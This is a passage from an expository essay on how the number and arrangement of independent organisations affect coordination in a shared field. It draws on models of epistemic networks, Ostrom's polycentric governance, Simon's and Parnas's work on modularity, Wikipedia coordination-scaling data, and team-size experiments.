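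*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and objects that Kitcher and Strevens implicitly rely on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If the first announced success may be false, a second one is very useful. A field of many credit-seekers may therefore explore widely and still accept wrong answers, unless somebody funds replication separately.

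### Sharing fewer results

Some supporters of independence even argue that researchers can know too much about each other's work. This argument comes mainly from a computer model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman presented in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

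Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the doctors don't know which. The true rate is 50.1%. Each doctor starts with a random belief about the new drug and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug looks better. All the doctors then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Because everyone already knows how well the old drug works, only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce useful evidence.

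Suppose doctors are comparing a new drug with an old one, and the new drug is better but gets a run of poor results by chance. If all the doctors see these results, they may all go back to the old drug, and nobody will produce the evidence that could correct the mistake. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, the results reach only some of them, and the others go on testing. In Zollman's simulations, rings and other sparse networks reached the truth more often, while fully connected groups settled on an answer faster.

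In 2010 he extended the model and found that the group needs to keep a variety of opinion for a while, which either few connections or stubborn initial beliefs can achieve. The variety has to be temporary, because a permanently split field would never adopt the better treatment. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a later review, argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by preserving different solutions until the group is ready to choose.

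Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. It was largest when the two drugs were almost equally good, the group was small, and each doctor collected little data in a round. The advantage never reversed, but they detected none in most of the settings they tried.

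In large groups, the ring was slightly more accurate than the fully connected network but much slower. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring found the truth in 100% of runs and took an average of 1,977 rounds. The fully connected group found it in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds. Few real fields would wait about 100 times as long to avoid an error in less than 1% of cases.

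This objection damages the argument for sharing less, but not the case for many actors. In the simulations, larger groups were more reliable even when everyone saw everything, because each added doctor brought evidence from another 1,000 patients per round. Splitting the same patients among more doctors would not have this effect. Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest two ways to guard against settling too early while still letting everyone use all the evidence. Some researchers can keep exploring the option that looks worse, or the field can demand more data before accepting a result.

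The historical evidence supports the model less than philosophers once thought. Zollman's main example was stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed mostly on acid for decades but which are now known to come largely from a bacterium. In the usual story, a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and the whole profession dropped the right idea because it trusted him. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Of 162 papers, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. Palmer's study is therefore unlikely to have ended this line of research, since others had already abandoned it.

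Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example than the bacterial theory will be easy to find, because when scientists reject a good theory too early, some of them usually keep defending it, and a controversy results. They also note that wide sharing gives more people the chance to spot a mistake. Their search covered only one language and one database, so it can't settle why the theory declined. Still, the evidence that too much sharing is dangerous comes mostly from models so far.

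Continental drift is a better example of the broader case for diversity. Kitcher notes that in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, knew these arguments but were not persuaded. They continued to develop the theory, and it was later vindicated. Their independent judgement kept it alive without anyone having to withhold information from them.

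### Redundancy as insurance

Having several actors can also protect a field when one fails. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument about government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had been on an airliner with a damaged rudder, and the pilot used other features of the aircraft to land. Landau thought that administrative reformers, who treated every overlap between agencies as waste, were removing government's equivalent of those features. He counted federalism and the two houses of Congress among the useful redundancies of American government.

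If one agency misses a danger 10% of the time, two independent agencies both miss it only 1% of the time, and three only 0.1%. Doubling the staff of the first agency might improve its work, but would not protect against a bad director or a mistaken doctrine. The argument applies when only one actor needs to succeed, so it does not cover steps subject to the unilateralist's curse, where a single actor's mistake is enough to cause harm.

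Adding actors can also change how each one behaves. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed, when agencies have their own policy preferences and can choose how hard to work. An inspector who knows that a colleague will check the same factory may check it less carefully. If this raises each inspector's failure rate from 10% to 40%, the two together miss 16% of dangers, while one careful inspector would miss only 10%. The pair does better than one careful inspector only if each inspector's failure rate stays below about 32%. Redundancy therefore works best when each actor remains responsible for its own results, or doesn't know when another will be checking.

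### Polycentric governance

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied what she called *polycentric* arrangements, in which many formally independent bodies govern the same field. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she looked back on her research into American policing. Reformers had wanted to merge small local police departments because they believed that so many must duplicate each other's work. In 80 metropolitan areas, Ostrom and her colleagues found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. The most efficient departments also produced more from the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few.

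This is stronger evidence than a model, but it comes from a favourable setting. Police departments divide their work by territory, so each knows which streets to patrol, and they are subject to state governments and courts. Laboratories or foundations that work on the same problem have neither fixed territories nor a common superior, so there is no reason to expect duplication to be equally rare among them.

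Ostrom held that formally independent bodies work as a system only to the extent that they take each other into account, by competing, making contracts or cooperating, and have some way of resolving conflicts. In a 2010 article on climate change, she argued that people will make sacrifices for a common aim if they trust each other and believe that most others are doing their part. That requires some way of checking whether others are doing so. She also warned that action at many levels can lead to inconsistent policies and free riding, and that polluters may move to places with weaker rules.

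Ostrom's earlier work on villages and associations that had managed forests, fisheries or irrigation for generations describes in more detail what the successful ones had in common. They usually had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and a say for users in changing those rules. They monitored behaviour, punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily, and had cheap ways of settling disputes. Higher authorities recognised their right to organise, and larger systems had several layers. These groups did a lot of coordinating, so her work supports having many centres of decision, but not the idea that they can ignore each other.

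### Shared assumptions, shared funders and copying

The case for many independent actors depends on how different their attempts are. In most fields, the attempts fall somewhere between being fully independent and all relying on one assumption. In a simple model of this dependence, each attempt has a 5% chance of success overall, but all of them need the same assumption to be true. They succeed or fail independently if it is true, and all fail if it is false.

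| Chance that the shared assumption is true | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

When attempts all rely on the same assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the chance that the assumption holds. If that chance is 20% and each attempt has a 5% chance of success on its own, going from 20 attempts to 100 adds almost nothing. Adding one attempt that relies on a different assumption, with the same 5% chance, raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to 24%.

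Researchers can come to share assumptions without contact. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that scientific problems and many of the possible approaches to them are public knowledge. People who have read the same papers tend to find the same approach promising. Kitcher's prize can spread them across known approaches, but it does not by itself produce a new one.

Shared funding can make actors less independent. Twenty charities of equal size have a fragmentation index of 0.95, but if a single foundation supports them all, the index for funders is zero. The charities have good reason to propose what the foundation already believes in, and if it loses interest they may all close in the same year. They offer little insurance and perhaps not much variety. The foundation could support people who disagree with it, much as the bomb programme supported rival methods, but this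 would depend on one actor's judgement, which having many actors was meant to avoid.

Copying has a similar effect. Suppose 21 foundations decide in turn between two programmes, each with private evidence that points to the better one 70% of the time. If each followed its own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But suppose each can see what the earlier ones chose, though not their evidence. Once the first two have chosen the same programme, the third and everyone after it have reason to follow them, even against their own evidence. The whole group then ends up with the worse programme about 16% of the time. The later foundations add money but no information, so the 21 endorsements reflect the evidence of only two foundations. They could avoid this by publishing their evidence along with their decisions, or by deciding before they look at what the others chose.

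## The case that arrangement matters more than number

Twenty-one foundations that decide separately can serve a field much better than twenty-one that copy each other. Some people conclude from cases like this that one can learn little from the number of actors without knowing who depends on whom. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only five hundred if the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting. If ten people share the job, with one dial each, they never need to speak as long as the safe clicks, but without the clicks nobody can tell whether their own dial is right until the other nine are right too, so all ten have to keep agreeing on what to try next.

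The size of the task matters as well. Romero, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2015), in *Coordination and Efficiency in Decentralized Collaboration*, studied about 3.4 million Wikipedia articles and 300,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers write software together. They used comments and edits to discussion pages as their measure of coordination. Extra coordination was most useful when many people worked on something small, and most wasteful when a few people worked on something large. The same twenty editors might therefore need to talk constantly about a short article and hardly at all about a long one. (The data are observational, so part of the pattern may come from the kind of project that attracts a crowd.)

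### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ a lot. The whole building takes several days to reach almost the same temperature.

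A table of the heat flows has a row and a column for each cubicle. The large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and all the other entries are zero or very small. According to Simon, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate, as the average temperature of the next room affects a room.

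If the entries instead record how much one organisation's work affects another's, the blocks are modules. A laboratory then has to follow its own module closely but needs only an occasional summary of the rest. Simon adds that once the temperature within a room has evened out, one thermometer is enough for all its cubicles. Similarly, a representative can speak for a module only once its members have mostly settled matters among themselves.

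Simon admitted that near-decomposability is a strong condition and that very few conceivable systems meet it. He thought systems in nature and society often do, and pointed to firms, where most people deal with a limited number of superiors, subordinates and colleagues. But in his own example of the economy, he had to make an exception for consumers, who have strong links to most industries. A foundation that pays for half a field would be a similar exception, since a change in its plans affects every module at once.

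Modules also help a system survive interruptions. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them ten at a time, so a phone call costs him only the unit in his hands. With a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (His estimate is rough. Counting every part they have to fit or refit gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000.)

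In a shared field, the interruption might be a lost grant or a director's departure. A group that has already published a usable dataset leaves something behind when it closes, whereas a group whose work has no value until forty others deliver theirs leaves nothing usable and may ruin their work too.

### Where to draw the lines

Dividing work into parts doesn't by itself make the parts independent. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing the same program among programmers. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes extra versions of each by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the versions alphabetically, so a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

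Most programmers would divide this job by steps. One part reads the lines, one makes the shifted versions, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth runs the other four. All of them depend on how the computer stores the text, so changing the storage means changing every part. Parnas's alternative has six parts, one of which handles storage. The others use it to get, say, the third letter of the second word, and don't depend on how the text is stored, so a change in storage affects only that one part.

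The finished program could be identical in both cases, and the number of parts is nearly the same, but the programmers need to know different amounts about each other's work. When they divide the job by steps, they first have to design the shared tables together, which is a large part of the job. In the alternative, they only have to agree on what each part will provide to the others, so they can start working separately much earlier. Parnas advises listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one to a single part that hides it from the rest.

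Suppose ten laboratories are compiling a record of river pollution. If one takes the samples, another cleans the data and a third analyses them, a new measuring instrument may disrupt them all. If each laboratory instead handles one river from start to finish and publishes its results in agreed units, it can replace its instruments without consulting the others. But a research field can't fully adopt Parnas's principle of information hiding, because people can't replicate a result without knowing how it was produced. The laboratories should still publish their methods, even though they don't need to read each other's to do their daily work.

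Parnas's evidence is slight. A good programmer could have written the whole program in a week or two, and he treated it as a large project only for the sake of argument. He didn't measure how long either division took. He also found that his own design had revealed too much, because it fixed an order for the shifted lines that the other parts did not need. If a designer in full control of a tiny project can divide it slightly wrong, a field without a designer will probably do worse.

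### One hundred organisations

A hundred organisations working on one problem need 4,950 links if every pair keeps in touch. If they form ten groups of ten, they need 45 links within each group and another 45 among the ten groups' representatives, or 495 in total. If each organisation links only to a separate hub, 100 links are enough.

| Arrangement | Links | Links held by the busiest body | Links between two ordinary members who are furthest apart |
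|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair in touch | 4,950 | 99 | 1 |
| Ten groups of ten | 495 | 18 | 3 |
| One separate hub | 100 | 100 | 2 |

Some information gets lost because representatives and hub staff have to shorten what they hear and may drop a detail that somebody else needed. If 90% of the useful content gets through each link, 81% arrives through the hub (two links) and 73% through two representatives (three links).

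News also travels more slowly. Suppose the groups and the representatives each meet once a month, on unrelated dates. News from a member of one group is then delayed by about half a month before each of three meetings, so it takes around six weeks to reach a member of another, whereas two organisations in direct contact could settle the matter by phone.

The hub takes over work from its members, who come to depend on it. If each link takes half an hour a week, the hub needs 50 hours of staff time a week, more than one full-time job. If it closes, all hundred organisations lose touch with each other. In the grouped arrangement, losing one representative cuts off only nine organisations, which can choose another. Hubs range from Wikipedia's administrators and bots to the controlling agent in some groups of AI agents.

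The most wasteful mistake may be to group organisations that have little need to work together. If only 300 of the 4,950 pairs depend on each other, groups based on those dependencies might contain 270 of these pairs and split the other 30 across groups. If somebody assigns the organisations at random, only about 27 of the 300 fall inside a group, because just one pair in eleven shares a group. The other 273 or so must either communicate through their representatives or set up direct links. If all the split pairs set up direct links, the total number of links is about 765, compared with about 525 for the well-chosen groups, and members waste much of the time they spend in group meetings.

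Counting links does not help in choosing the groups. Ten organisations that depend on each other every week should not be split just because twenty groups of five would need only 390 links.

### Three ways to run a network

Somebody also has to call the meetings and settle disputes. Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, distinguish three ways of doing this in a network, which they define as three or more legally independent organisations working towards a collective goal as well as their own. Under shared governance the members run the network together. Alternatively one member can act as the lead organisation, or a separate administrative body can do the job. Provan and Kenis propose that each form works best under different conditions:

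| Form | Number of members | Trust | Agreement on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Few | Widespread among members | High |
| Lead organisation | Moderate | Sparse, and centred on the leader | Moderately low |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate to many | Moderate, with members monitoring the body | Moderately high |

They suggest that shared governance is most likely to work with fewer than six to eight organisations, which fits research on small groups, though a network with a lot of trust should manage more. Larger networks either neglect common problems or spend a great deal of time on them. Members may also burn out, leaving a few to do most of the work.

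A lead organisation can work with less agreement among members because it makes most of the decisions itself. This arrangement is efficient, but the lead organisation may favour its own needs, and the other members may lose interest. A separate body has to involve at least some members in large decisions, while its staff handle routine ones. Members may still find it bureaucratic. By these criteria, the hundred organisations should set up a separate body if they broadly agree on what they want. If they hardly agree at all, Provan and Kenis think there may be little point to a network.

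Provan and Kenis's advice on interdependence seems to conflict with Thompson's. Thompson recommended mutual adjustment where each party's work depends on the others', while Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to struggle when tasks are highly interdependent, because members may lack skills such as quality monitoring or conflict resolution. The two views can be reconciled if the groups are small. Five laboratories that depend on each other can adjust among themselves and leave relations with the other ninety-five to a hub.

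There is little evidence for any of these conditions. *Modes of network governance revisited* (Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the original article and concluded that all eight of its propositions still needed verification. It found that the evidence on why networks adopt a particular form was small and mostly anecdotal. About 85% of the studies were case studies, and only 47 focused explicitly on whether networks were effective. Kenis helped devise the scheme, so this criticism does not come from an opponent. The table is a reasonable starting point for a field choosing a form of governance, but nobody has tested its thresholds.

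### Registers, standards, division and merger

A field can also coordinate without a governing body, or with one that has only a narrow task. The following four devices differ in what they require of members and in how many actors have to agree.

| Device | What each member has to do | Whose agreement it needs | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of work in progress | Report its plans and look up those of others | The founder's, then each user's | Whether anybody changes their plans |
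| Common standards | Change its formats or methods | Enough users to repay the change | Who works on what |
| Division of topics | Leave some topics to others | Nearly everyone working on them | Who checks the results |
| Merger | Give up its independence | Only the merging organisations' | How the new organisation divides its work |

PROSPERO is a public register of planned systematic reviews, which collect and assess the existing research on a question, usually in medicine. In *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, Beresford, Walker and Stewart examined 1,054 reviews registered during the pandemic and found that 138 (13%) were registered after a similar one. Of the 138 authors, 41 answered a survey, and most of them said they had seen similar reviews before registering. Their most common reason for going ahead was that their own question or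 analysis differed.

So people often got the information from the register and went ahead anyway. But the study, by members of the team that runs PROSPERO, does not show how much duplication the register prevents, because it could not count researchers who found a similar review and dropped their own plan before registering it.

Common standards have worked well for gene sequences. Since the 1980s, the main American, European and Japanese databases have developed common rules for describing sequences, and they exchange new entries daily. A researcher who submits a sequence to one therefore reaches the users of all three, even though the databases remain separate. But the rules do not stop two laboratories from sequencing the same gene.

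The Human Genome Project is a well-known example of dividing topics. Twenty centres in six countries shared out the genome, largely by chromosome or region, and announced its completion in April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original plan. The early finish was only partly due to the division, because the project was also racing Celera, a private company that had stayed outside the division and sequenced the genome separately. The genome is also unusually easy to divide, since the sequence of one chromosome doesn't depend on that of another. Aid donors have made agreements to divide countries and sectors among themselves, but they have no such natural boundaries to follow.

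Mergers require the most of members, and the benefits are not assured. Between 1997 and 2006, about half of England's short-term general hospitals were involved in a merger. The economists Martin Gaynor, Mauro Laudicella and Carol Propper examined the effects on finances, productivity, waiting times and clinical quality, and found little evidence of any gain apart from a reduction in activity. English hospitals already answered to the same government, so they may have had less to gain from merging than fully independent organisations would. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that mergers remove coordination costs, since they may only move them inside one organisation.

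### Who designs the arrangement, and who pays

Somebody has to design and pay for all of these devices, so Olson's problem of collective action applies to them. Anyone can read a public register without adding to it. The first organisations to adopt a standard bear the burden of changing while few others use the standard. Dividing up topics is harder still, because somebody has to accept the dull topics and the ones unlikely to succeed, and an organisation that stays outside the agreement can work on whatever it likes.

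One actor may be willing to pay alone, as the British government does for PROSPERO. But *What evidence syntheses reveal about PROSPERO, INPLASY, OSF, the Research Registry* reports that considerable delays developed as submissions grew, and that the register has historically given priority to submissions from Britain. Several alternative registers have since appeared. They handle some of the submissions, but a researcher who wants to know what others are planning may now have to search more than one register.

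Provan and Kenis list other ways to pay for a network's administration. A lead organisation can cover the cost itself, collect contributions from members, or seek outside grants and control access to them. A government or funder can also require organisations to form a network. Most of these options give one actor more power over the rest, so the case for arranging actors better depends partly on the case for having larger ones.

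Money doesn't settle how a field should be organised. Parnas knew his program well enough to list the decisions that were likely to change, but in a young field nobody may know which results will depend on which. The groups that make sense at the start may therefore not fit the work five years later. By then they will have their own budgets, and their staff and representatives will have reasons to keep the old divisions. Provan and Kenis also expect that a network which has handed its governance to a lead organisation or a separate body will rarely return to shared governance. A young field might therefore do better to begin with a register or a common standard, which it can easily abandon, than with a merger.

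## How fast coordination costs rise in human groups

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of actors, and in the time model behind Brooks's law, coordination costs do too. In the human groups researchers have measured, these costs mostly grow more slowly. On Wikipedia, where the evidence is best, arguments still grow faster than the number of contributors, so each person working on a crowded article has more arguing to do. Software projects and laboratory experiments give some idea of how group size affects output. There is much less research on groups of separate organisations, which most closely resemble a shared field.

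### Arguments and supervision on Wikipedia

Each Wikipedia article has a talk page where contributors discuss what it should contain. Contributors can also revert changes they dislike, which restores an earlier version. In *What makes Individual I's a Collective We*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured two-way coordination by the number of reverts and the length of talk pages. For one-way coordination, they counted edits by administrators, who can block users and protect pages, and by bots, programs that do routine jobs such as removing obvious vandalism. Their main sample was 26,014 articles on important subjects.

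They fitted each quantity with a power law:

*Y* = *Y*₀*N*^*β*

*Y* is the amount of coordination, *N* is the number of people who have ever edited the article, and *Y*₀ is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how fast coordination grows with *N*. Coordination grows in proportion to *N* if *β* is 1, and faster if *β* is higher. Doubling *N* multiplies *Y* by 2^*β*, whatever the size of the article.

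| Quantity | Exponent | Growth with twice as many contributors | Growth with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | about 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Reverts and length of discussion | 1.3 | 2.5 times | 20 times |
| Edits | 1.01 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Administrators' activity | 0.9 | 1.9 times | 8 times |
| Bots' activity | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 times |

An article with twice as many contributors has about 2.5 times as much discussion, or 23% more per contributor. It has only 1.9 times as much administrator activity, or 7% less per contributor.

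When Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all English articles, the exponents changed little (1.24 for reverts, 1.38 for discussion, 0.91 for administrators and 0.68 for bots). The exponents vary more by subject. The exponent for discussion is about 1.1 in mathematics and everyday life but about 1.5 in history and in philosophy and religion. With ten times as many contributors, an article would have 13 times as much discussion at an exponent of 1.1 and 32 times as much at 1.5. Coordination can also differ between biographies with similar numbers of contributors. The article on Phil Spector, a record producer convicted of murder, has needed far more coordination than the one on Victor Hugo.

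These figures compare different articles rather than tracking one article as it grows. If contested subjects attract both more contributors and more quarrels, adding people to a quiet article would cause fewer quarrels than the exponent implies.

The length of a talk page is also a poor measure of time spent coordinating, because it reflects what people write but not what they read. If every contributor read the whole page, total reading would grow with *N* × *N*^1.3, or *N*^2.3, faster than the number of pairs of contributors. Most contributors surely don't read that much, but the total hours spent could still grow faster than the page.

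### Where reverts would overtake edits

Reverts grow faster than edits as the number of contributors, *N*, rises. Yoon and colleagues fit edits as 2.21*N*^1.01 and reverts as 0.04*N*^1.31. By these formulas, an article with 1,000 contributors has about 14 reverts for every 100 edits, and one with 10,000 has about 29. Reverts would equal edits at about 642,000 contributors, which Yoon and colleagues describe as a point of potential collapse.

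That number is an extrapolation. Most articles in the sample have around 1,000 contributors, and Yoon and colleagues describe even the largest, on George W. Bush, as only approaching the range where reverts seriously hamper the work. Their formulas give one revert for every three edits at about 16,500 contributors. The crossing point is also extremely sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent for reverts were 1.24, as it is for the whole encyclopedia, and nothing else changed, the crossing point would be about 38 million contributors.

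A more basic problem with the predicted collapse is that Wikipedia records a revert as an edit. If the count of edits includes reverts, reverts can never outnumber edits, so the trend would have to level off first. Administrators would probably have locked the page long before then. The rise from 14 to 29 reverts per 100 edits is much better evidence of a growing burden than the predicted collapse is.

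### Square growth inside modules

Arguments probably grow more slowly than the number of pairs because contributors form clusters, or modules. Yoon and colleagues drew a network for each article, linking contributors who had mentioned each other in the editing history. Almost 92% of the mentions were reverts, so the networks mainly show who undid whose work. They split into clear modules, and the number of modules grew as *N*^0.69. An article with ten times as many contributors therefore has about five times as many modules, each about twice as large.

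In the model that Yoon and colleagues built on this finding, people deal only with members of their own module. If *β*ₘ is the exponent for the number of modules, and dealings within a module grow with its size to the power *α*, the exponent for two-way coordination is

*β*ₘ + *α*(1 − *β*ₘ)

Suppose everyone within a module deals with everyone else, so that *α* is 2, and let *β*ₘ be 0.7. The exponent is then 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3, as observed. Ten times as many contributors form five times as many modules. Each module is twice the size and has four times as many dealings, so the total number of dealings is 20 times as high.

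So costs may grow with the square, but only inside modules. This explanation is attractive and fits Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems. However, the model's agreement with the data doesn't test it, because Yoon and colleagues calculated *α* from the observed exponent of 1.3 instead of measuring it.

The model also explains supervision. Contributors first try to settle a dispute among themselves, and some disputes then go to an administrator or a bot. As a module gains experience, for instance by writing down what it has already decided, fewer disputes need outside help. The exponent for one-way coordination is

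*β*ₘ + *α*(1 − *β*ₘ)(1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the rate of learning, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect learning. With no learning the exponent is 1.3, so supervision grows as fast as the arguments do. It falls below 1 only if *γ* is more than a half. Values of two-thirds and 1 reproduce the exponents for administrators and bots, though again Yoon and colleagues chose them to fit.

If the model is right, appointing a supervisor does not by itself make a larger group easier to coordinate. The group also has to turn old disputes into rules. There is some evidence for this in older articles, which rely more on bots and established rules and less on argument. Articles that have many contributors but are not old do not show the same shift. A field that grows quickly may therefore have to manage for years without the rules that would save it work.

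After allowing for size, Yoon and colleagues found that articles with unusually active administrators tended to have more coordination of every kind, probably because administrators go where the trouble is. In a weaker pattern, which accounted for 23% of the remaining variation, articles with more activity by bots and administrators had less arguing and reverting.

*How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about modules after comparing regulatory functions well beyond Wikipedia, from genes that control other genes to managers in companies. Their model predicts that regulatory costs grow faster than size in small systems where everyone mixes, and in proportion to size or more slowly in large systems made of modules. They report that the data agree, and that social and economic systems with a wider range of occupations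 tend to have higher regulatory costs than their size would predict. Yang and Kempes also worked on the Wikipedia study, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

### Output per programmer

Wikipedia's records show how much contributors argue, but not how much less they get done. Studies of software projects come closer to measuring output, but two of them reached opposite results. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found that developers in larger open-source teams each produce less. Sornette and colleagues (2014) found that a team's total output grows faster than its membership, so each developer produces more.

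Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to explain the disagreement. The group included all three people who wrote the 2016 study, so it was not neutral. The two earlier studies measured output differently, which might explain why they disagreed. The 2014 study counted commits, which are saved sets of changes and vary greatly in size, while the 2016 study counted the characters that developers changed. Gote and colleagues tried eight measures, including commits, lines, characters and code complexity. Output per developer fell with team size on all eight, so the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

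Gote and colleagues suspect the choice of projects instead. Of the roughly 162,000 suitable projects they found on GitHub, about 59% had two to four developers, and only 28 had more than 871. A random sample would consist almost entirely of small teams, so they drew projects from ten size ranges, spanning 2 to 1,711 developers. Their final sample had 201 projects, over 100,000 developers and more than 3 million commits.

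In samples of small teams, developers can appear more productive in larger teams because they edit the code of more colleagues as the team grows, and developers who do so tend to produce more. Suppose developers who edit the code of two colleagues produce 10 units each in a team of eight and 8 in a team of sixteen, while those who edit the code of five produce 15 in the smaller team and 12 in the larger. With the number of colleagues held fixed, developers produce less in the larger team. But if most developers in teams of eight work with two colleagues and most in teams of sixteen work with five, average output is close to 10 units in the smaller teams and 12 in the larger, so the larger teams look more productive. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the GitHub data, the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits stops rising at around 50 developers, so the reversal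 would mostly affect samples of small teams. Gote and colleagues offer this as a conjecture about the earlier studies.

Gote and colleagues treat the apparent gain in small teams as an error, but it may be partly real. If joining a larger team gives developers useful partners, anyone deciding whether to add a person should count that benefit. When they looked at size alone, output per developer peaked on two of the eight measures, at 7 people on one and 19 on the other. The peaks disappeared once they allowed for how people worked together, and they warn against taking either number as the best team size.

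Doubling a team goes with a 22 to 30% fall in output per developer if the number of partners and the share of edits to other people's code stay the same. If these can change, the coefficients imply a smaller fall of 13 to 21%, so the doubled team still produces 58 to 74% more in total. In the time model for Brooks's law, adding people beyond a certain point slows the whole project. These averages show no such point, but they don't refute Brooks, because an open-source project, unlike the late projects he described, can keep finding new things to build.

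Coordination may not account for the whole fall in average output. Gote and colleagues count everyone who contributed code in a 42-week period as a team member, so someone who corrects one line counts as much as a full-time maintainer. If large projects attract more occasional contributors, average output drops even if coordination takes no extra effort.

Team size alone also explains only 2 to 11% of the difference between projects, depending on the measure. Adding the number of partners and the share of edits to other people's code raises this to between a third and a half. According to the same coefficients, when the share of edits to other people's code rises by ten percentage points, output per developer is 10 to 28% lower, about the same drop as when the team doubles. This supports Parnas's advice to divide a program so that people rarely need to edit each other's work.

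### Teams of two and four

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to teams at random, so differences between large and small teams don't come from the kind of people each attracts. In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) had 80 business students build a 188-piece LEGO set in teams of two or four. On average, teams of four finished in about 28 minutes and pairs in 36, but the larger teams used 54% more labor (112 person-minutes instead of 72).

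An earlier experiment with 67 teams and a smaller model gave a 45% difference, but 20 teams ran out of time, so the researchers recorded the 30-minute limit for them. Larger teams still took more person-minutes when the researchers excluded those 20 teams.

Person-minutes include everyone's time until the model is finished, so some of the loss may come from people waiting for a piece or watching others build. Two group sizes are also too few to show how the cost grows. Going from two people to four raises the number of pairs from one to six, but the results could fit either a cost that grows with the number of pairs or one that grows linearly with group size.

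Staats and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people anticipate these costs. Before building, the students guessed 34 person-minutes for a pair and 43 for a team of four. Another 197 students, who made estimates but did not build, guessed 50 and 47, so on average they expected the larger team to need no extra work. Three-quarters of the builders and 84% of the non-builders underestimated how much more work a team of four would need than a pair. When the non-builders explained their answers, 54% mentioned a benefit of having more people and only 38% mentioned a drawback. Those who gave more weight to the benefits made larger errors.

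Professionals make the same mistake, though apparently a much smaller one. Staats and colleagues examined 1,118 projects at a large software company, where trained staff estimated the hours in advance. The median team had 12 people. On teams with about 18 more people, actual hours ran 3.5 percentage points higher relative to the estimate. The company may have added people to projects that were already in trouble, which would make large teams look worse, but the result held when the researchers counted only the people present at a project's midpoint.

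Staff at that company see how their estimates turn out, and bad ones cost the firm money. A funder that supports a fifteenth organisation in a field gets no such feedback, because the extra meetings take up the other fourteen organisations' time. So its errors may be more like the students' than the professionals'.

Neither LEGO experiment tested whether a larger team does better work, since every team had to copy the same model. Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020) measured accuracy as well as speed in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*. They asked 195 people to classify photographs from automatic cameras in a national park in Mozambique. Participants had to spot the animals, count them, name the species, describe what they were doing and say whether any young were present. Some had first practised on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart, and others on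 a mixture of easier animals. In the test, everyone classified antelopes, either alone or in a pair that had to agree on each picture.

People working alone were faster than pairs, whatever their training. On most tasks, pairs spent time agreeing but were no more accurate. The exception was naming the species, the hardest task, where people without antelope training did better with a trained partner than alone or with another untrained person. Trained people gained nothing from a partner. By the end, people working alone had improved their accuracy by 40%, compared with 24% for pairs in which both were trained.

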